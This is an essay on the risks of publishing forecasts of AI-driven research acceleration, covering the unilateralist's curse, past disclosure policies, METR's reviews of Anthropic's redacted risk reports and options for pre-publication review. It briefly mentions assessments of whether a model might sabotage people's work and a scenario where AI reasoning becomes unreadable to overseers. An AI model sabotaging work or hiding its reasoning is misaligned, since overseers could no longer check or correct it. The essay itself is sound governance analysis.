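The people who gain most from a publication are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it for themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". The leading labs are mostly above it, because they know more about automated research than outside forecasters do. Most of the public is below it, since an ordinary reader can't build a data centre. A company a year behind the leaders could be inside it, and so could a large investor or a rich government with no programme of its own. (The leaders may still react to the attention a forecast gets, even if they learn nothing from it.)

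How much a forecast helps defenders depends on which problem it describes. If a forecaster notices that a lab's employees could easily copy its model weights, the lab can fix the problem, much as a software company can. A race between countries is more like the master key, because stopping one requires governments to pass laws and agree on inspections, which could take years. A forecast helps defenders more if it contributes to that work, for instance by explaining how one country could check what another was doing in its data centres.

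Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the common excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. By this standard, a forecaster can fairly argue for publishing something because the labs have already worked it out, but not because a rival forecaster is about to publish it.

They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more to help misuse than to prevent it in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They had in mind programs that could write fake news or imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone. They deliberately left out the other benefits of publication, such as civilian control over science, and said their analysis should be only one input to a decision. That omission is serious for forecasts, because a warning is meant to give the public some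 control over what the labs do.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose five well-meaning groups hold the same unpublished measurement of how fast AI is speeding up research. Releasing it would be harmful, but each group independently has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five hold back is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one releases it is about 67%. With *N* groups that each have a chance *p* of making the mistake, the chance of a release is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

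Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It can arise even when no one is selfish or biased, because the group with the most optimistic estimate acts and so decides for everyone.

Giving every group a veto causes the opposite problem. Suppose now that the measurement would be a useful warning, and each group has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it harmful. If any one of them can block it, it stays secret 67% of the time. A majority vote does much better in both cases:

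| Who decides? | Chance that a harmful text comes out | Chance that a useful text stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Any one group can release it | 67% | 0.03% |
| A majority of the five | 6% | 6% |
| Any one group can veto it | 0.03% | 67% |

These figures assume that the groups make their mistakes independently. If all five took their opinion from the same adviser, they would be right or wrong together, and every figure in the table would be 20%. If they did so half the time and judged independently otherwise, a harmful text would get out 44% of the time under free release and 13% of the time under a majority vote. People who forecast AI progress know one another and comment on one another's drafts, so their mistakes are probably far from independent. This weakens the curse, but it also makes a vote less of a safeguard.

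The simplest remedy that Bostrom and colleagues propose is for the groups to share their reasoning, although in some cases they disagree about whether to share the information at all. Another is for each group to demand stronger evidence before it acts alone. In one version of their model, if only one group can act, it should do so whenever its estimate of the net benefit is above zero. If two groups can act, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and if four can, for an estimate of about 1, where 1 is the typical size of an error. A group that is alone in wanting to publish should take that as a sign that it may be mistaken.

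One of the historical examples in Bostrom and colleagues' paper resembles an AI race. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might make an immensely powerful bomb, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was already working on one and confided in colleagues. According to the paper, this started the British bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

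The curse applies most clearly to information that any of several groups could release, such as a result every leading lab has found privately. It applies less clearly to a particular scenario, because only its authors can publish it. But several groups could write an alarming scenario at any time, and the public will mostly read those by the writers who worry least about publicity.

Some critics think the curse doesn't deserve its bad reputation. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that, judging by history, it isn't clear more conformity would have been better. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought it wrong. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects to treating the curse as a problem for every kind of agent, since agents who allow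 for the possibility that they are the most optimistic can avoid much of it.

Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones. They also accept that a vote could include outsiders affected by the decision. Including outsiders matters a great deal for forecasts of AI research. If Kokotajlo had needed a majority of people with inside knowledge of automated AI research to approve *AI 2027*, most of the voters would have worked for the companies he was warning about.

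### What AI organisations have tried

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It then released larger versions in stages. Meanwhile, two master's students at Brown University built and published their own copy to show that the delay was futile. OpenAI released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

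Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) report in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* that some researchers supported OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2, but one prominent critic suggested it was either futile or a strategy to create media hype. Richard Socher of Salesforce first objected that such models weren't dangerous. Shevlane and Dafoe recount that when his own team released one in full, he argued that they were dangerous and that this was a reason for openness. Withholding GPT-2 made it famous, whatever OpenAI intended. The company didn't release the weights of its next model, GPT-3, and sold access to it instead, so an ordinary business model replaced a precaution against misuse. OpenAI resumed releasing the weights of some language models in 2025.

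The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, went much further. In November 2018 it announced that it would keep most new research results private unless someone made a specific case for releasing them. Two years later it reported that the research programme behind this policy had largely failed. Outsiders couldn't learn much from the failure because they had seen so little of the work. MIRI later came to depend on publicity. In 2024 it made communication and policy its priorities, and the following year its president, Soares, published his book warning about superintelligence.

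Ajeya Cotra's draft report of September 2020 is the nearest precedent among forecasts. Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated when transformative AI might arrive, with a median of about 2050, which she moved to 2040 in 2022. She posted the draft on the LessWrong forum and asked readers not to spread it widely in abbreviated form, such as charts on social media. Her stated reasons were that the draft might contain errors and didn't represent her employer's official view, though people sometimes cite the request as a precaution against speeding up AI. Specialists got time to criticise the report before it became news, but Karnofsky and Alexander both summarised its conclusions for large audiences within two years.

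A California law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. They may redact these to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The law doesn't apply to independent forecasters, and it doesn't require companies to have an outsider check their redactions before publication.

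Many AI researchers would accept some kind of review. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2019 survey of 524 researchers who had published at leading conferences, 59% of whom supported pre-publication review of work with some chance of harmful effects. Only 17% of the people contacted responded, and the question was about research, so this is weak evidence of support for reviewing forecasts.

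### METR's checks on Anthropic

The most useful recent example is Anthropic, which has let METR compare its public reports with fuller private versions. In October 2025 Anthropic published a report on whether its Claude Opus 4 model might sabotage people's work. It asked METR to comment publicly on what kind of material it had redacted and why, whether the redactions struck a fair balance, and whether they affected METR's disagreements with the report.

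The redactions were small. They covered details such as how Anthropic trains its models and filters their training data, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR thought they were justified on balance. It also asked Anthropic to summarise some hidden evidence about how much more capable Opus 4 was than an earlier model. Anthropic then stated in the final report that METR had seen an estimate of the increase in effective computing power.

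A check on redactions can miss evidence that a company never put in its report. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that the section on the risks of automated research in another Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion. The section's argument relied partly on evidence that Anthropic hadn't published, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* didn't assess whether leaving it out was appropriate.

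The terms of METR's work have also changed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, though it did neither. For the November assessment of research speed, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted information. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

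This arrangement showed readers that Anthropic was less sure in private than in public about how much AI was speeding up its research. In August it had told the public that the speedup was significant, but not yet a factor of two. In the private version, quoted by Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the company wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", although it thought its central estimate of just under two was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

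Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company shows evaluators some information it withholds from the public, because it could help malicious people or is commercially sensitive, and lets them publish their conclusions. The drawback is that nobody else can check whether the evidence supports a different interpretation. METR concedes that much of the hidden evidence can be interpreted in several ways, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to put it all together. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get a report at all, and urged Congress to subpoena the redacted material.

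METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates*, so it can probably survive a quarrel with any one company. But it can't do this kind of assessment unless Anthropic gives it access.

### Five ways to review a forecast

A forecaster could use a checklist, ask outside readers to review the forecast, brief some people privately before publication, give the full text only to vetted readers, or submit the forecast to a standing board.

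| | Speed | Independence | Enforceability | Risk of leaks | Risk of capture by labs or governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | Days | None | None | None | Low |
| Outside readers | About two weeks | Fair, if the authors choose critics | The authors' promise | Some | Low, if the readers are varied |
| Private briefing | About a month | Low | None | Some | High, if the recipient can delay publication |
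| Tiered access | Months to set up | Depends on who does the vetting | Contracts | Grows with each new reader | High, if the labs own the data |
| Standing board | One to three months | Good on paper | Weak without a law | Some | High |

**Checklist.** This costs almost nothing, so there is little excuse for not having one. A useful one for forecasts might ask:

1. Who could do something after reading this that they couldn't do, or wouldn't have thought of doing, before?
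2. Would a vaguer version of any passage support the same conclusion?
3. Would an official in Beijing or Washington read any of this as a threat or a plan?
4. What will someone believe who sees only the title and one chart?
5. Does any conclusion rest on evidence that readers can't see, and does the text admit it?

The weakness of a checklist that authors apply to their own work is that people who have spent a year on a forecast nearly always want to publish it. Under the unilateralist's curse, the authors most likely to underestimate the danger are also the most likely to approve their own forecasts.

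**Outside readers.** More than 100 people commented on *AI 2027*, but judging whether a story is plausible is different from judging what harm it could do. Five or seven readers would be enough to judge the harm. They should include a computer security specialist, someone who advises investors, someone who knows Chinese policy well and at least one person who thinks the forecast is wrong. If a majority objects to a passage, the authors should change it or explain in print why they kept it. No reader should have a veto, for the reason shown in the table on voting.

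Outside readers can leak a draft, but this hardly matters for most of a forecast, because it is about to be published anyway. The authors can show the few sensitive passages only to readers competent to judge them.

**A private briefing** suits a forecast that reveals a weakness somebody can fix. The forecaster tells the affected lab, sets a deadline and publishes after it passes. A month is a reasonable default, since people who find software flaws often wait that long before publishing. The forecaster should state the deadline, so that nobody mistakes silence for approval, as Wein did with his milk paper.

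Briefing a government privately about who will win an AI race is much more dangerous. It gives the strategic claims to the national security officials Karnofsky worried about before anyone who might object to a race has seen them. If forecasters want to brief officials early, they should also describe ways to reach an agreement, and they should publish soon afterwards regardless of how the officials respond.

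**Tiered access** worked for the DNA screening team, which used it for data that only specialists needed. It can't work for a whole forecast, because a public warning has to reach people who would never apply to read it. Tiered access suits measurements from inside the labs, and METR's access to Anthropic is already a small version of this.

Anyone who holds such data becomes a target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March 2026. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security.

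Labs also have reasons for secrecy other than safety. Whittlestone and Ovadya warn that a lab could use the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep research advances to itself. Someone other than the lab should therefore choose who sees the data. Anthropic's structure already provides one way to do this. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, could have requested an outside review of the August report but hadn't.

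A standing board would bring consistency and experience, but it would be too slow. The NSABB took five and a half weeks for its first review of the bird flu papers, and the new American board for dangerous biology normally has 90 days. If the AI Futures Project had submitted its November 2026 timelines update to a board that took 90 days, it would have received an answer in February 2027, when the event it was forecasting would already be happening, according to the group's adjusted model.

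Finding members for a review board would also be difficult. Many of the people who understand automated AI research work for the labs, used to work for them or rely on them for access. A board of officials might favour forecasts that justify a national project over those that criticise one.

An American board would also struggle to stop anyone from publishing. In 1979 the US government sued to block an article in *The Progressive* magazine on how the hydrogen bomb works. It won a temporary order but dropped the case after another publication printed similar information. The government would have a far weaker case against a forecast of AI research than it had against a bomb design.

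A board would be more useful for judging the labs' redactions. Laws such as SB 53 already require companies to publish certain documents, so a board could have the power to inspect the full versions and order the companies to restore whatever they had no good reason to hide.

For independent forecasters, the best combination is a checklist at the outline stage, a two-week review by outside readers before publication, and a private warning to any lab whose security the forecast describes. This is quick enough to be realistic, though like the other options on the list, it can't stop a determined author.

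### What to do with each ingredient

Whittlestone and Ovadya separate the question of what a researcher releases from the questions of when and to whom. This distinction is useful for forecasts because little in them needs to be kept secret from everyone forever.

| Ingredient | Treatment | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Publish, reworded | Give a range with probabilities, and keep the year out of the title |
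| Trend data | Publish | Share a lab's confidential data with outside evaluators and publish their conclusions |
| Causal mechanism | Publish | Explain the bottlenecks as fully as the feedback loop |
| Technical ideas | Publish what is already public | Describe new ideas by their effects and show the details to a few specialists |
| Security weaknesses | Share privately first | Tell the lab, then publish the type of weakness without the steps |
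| Strategic claims | Publish, reworded | State how uncertain they are and what winning would cost the winner |
| Story | Publish | Give a cooperative ending as much detail as the race |

The easiest decision is to publish the mechanism. The leading labs already know it, and regulators can't write sensible rules without understanding it. Some less capable readers may learn from it that automating research is the way to catch up, but a forecast without it would offer little more than dates.

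Technical ideas need more care when they are new. The plot of *AI 2027* needs a reason why people can no longer follow an AI system's reasoning. It uses neuralese, which was already public, so naming it revealed little. If the authors had thought of an unpublished method that worked better, they could have written only that OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional company, found a way to make its models think faster but less readably, without changing the story or the warning. An outside specialist could have confirmed that the method was plausible, and the authors could have reported that.

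The side box on theft is the clearest candidate for redaction in *AI 2027*. General readers need to know that an insider could help a foreign government copy a model before the company noticed. They don't need an estimate of how long the copying would take or an account of how the spies would do it, though labs need both to decide what to fix. Cutting the box now would achieve little and might draw attention to it, but future scenario writers could send such a passage to the labs' security teams and publish a summary.

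The strategic claims have to stay, but a writer can avoid presenting a guess as a fact. For example, the writer could give the probability that a two-month lead will decide who controls the future, describe what would have to be true for that to happen, and add that knowledge may leak too fast for anyone to stay ahead. This should be more accurate, and, in the terms of formal race models, it keeps readers from assuming that the contest is more decisive than the evidence suggests.

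Forecasters who remove material should follow METR's example and tell readers what kind of material is missing and whether the conclusions depend on it. They should keep this explanation brief to avoid the kind of publicity that GPT-2 got.

### Changes that remove nothing

A Chinese official reading *AI 2027* won't find a future that China would want to help bring about, even in the slowdown ending. The AI Futures Project described one fifteen months later in a separate document, *AI 2040*, which many readers of the first scenario will never read.

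A forecaster could describe the race and the agreement in the same document at equal length. The cooperative ending would need its own dates and mechanisms, including who makes the first offer, what inspectors look at, what each country gives up and how the agreement survives a suspected violation. The two endings don't have to be equally likely, but if the forecaster thinks an agreement has only a 10% chance, the document should include that estimate, since a comforting ending could otherwise make readers complacent.

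They could also make the danger harder to separate from the hype. A chart of the progress multipliers in *AI 2027* could include a second line showing that OpenBrain's staff become less able to check what their systems are doing as the multiplier rises. Anyone who copied the chart for a sales presentation would have to copy the warning too, or edit it out.

The order of the text matters for the same reason. Like Karnofsky, the author of a scenario can put the danger first, by saying in the opening paragraphs that the winner of the race may lose control of what it has built. This needn't spoil the plot. (Adding a canary string takes another minute.)

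Before publishing, forecasters can test whether any of this works by giving drafts to a few dozen people who don't follow AI and asking them a week later what they remember. If most of them remember the year and the lead over China, but not why winning could be disastrous for the winner, the forecasters should rearrange the draft and test it again.
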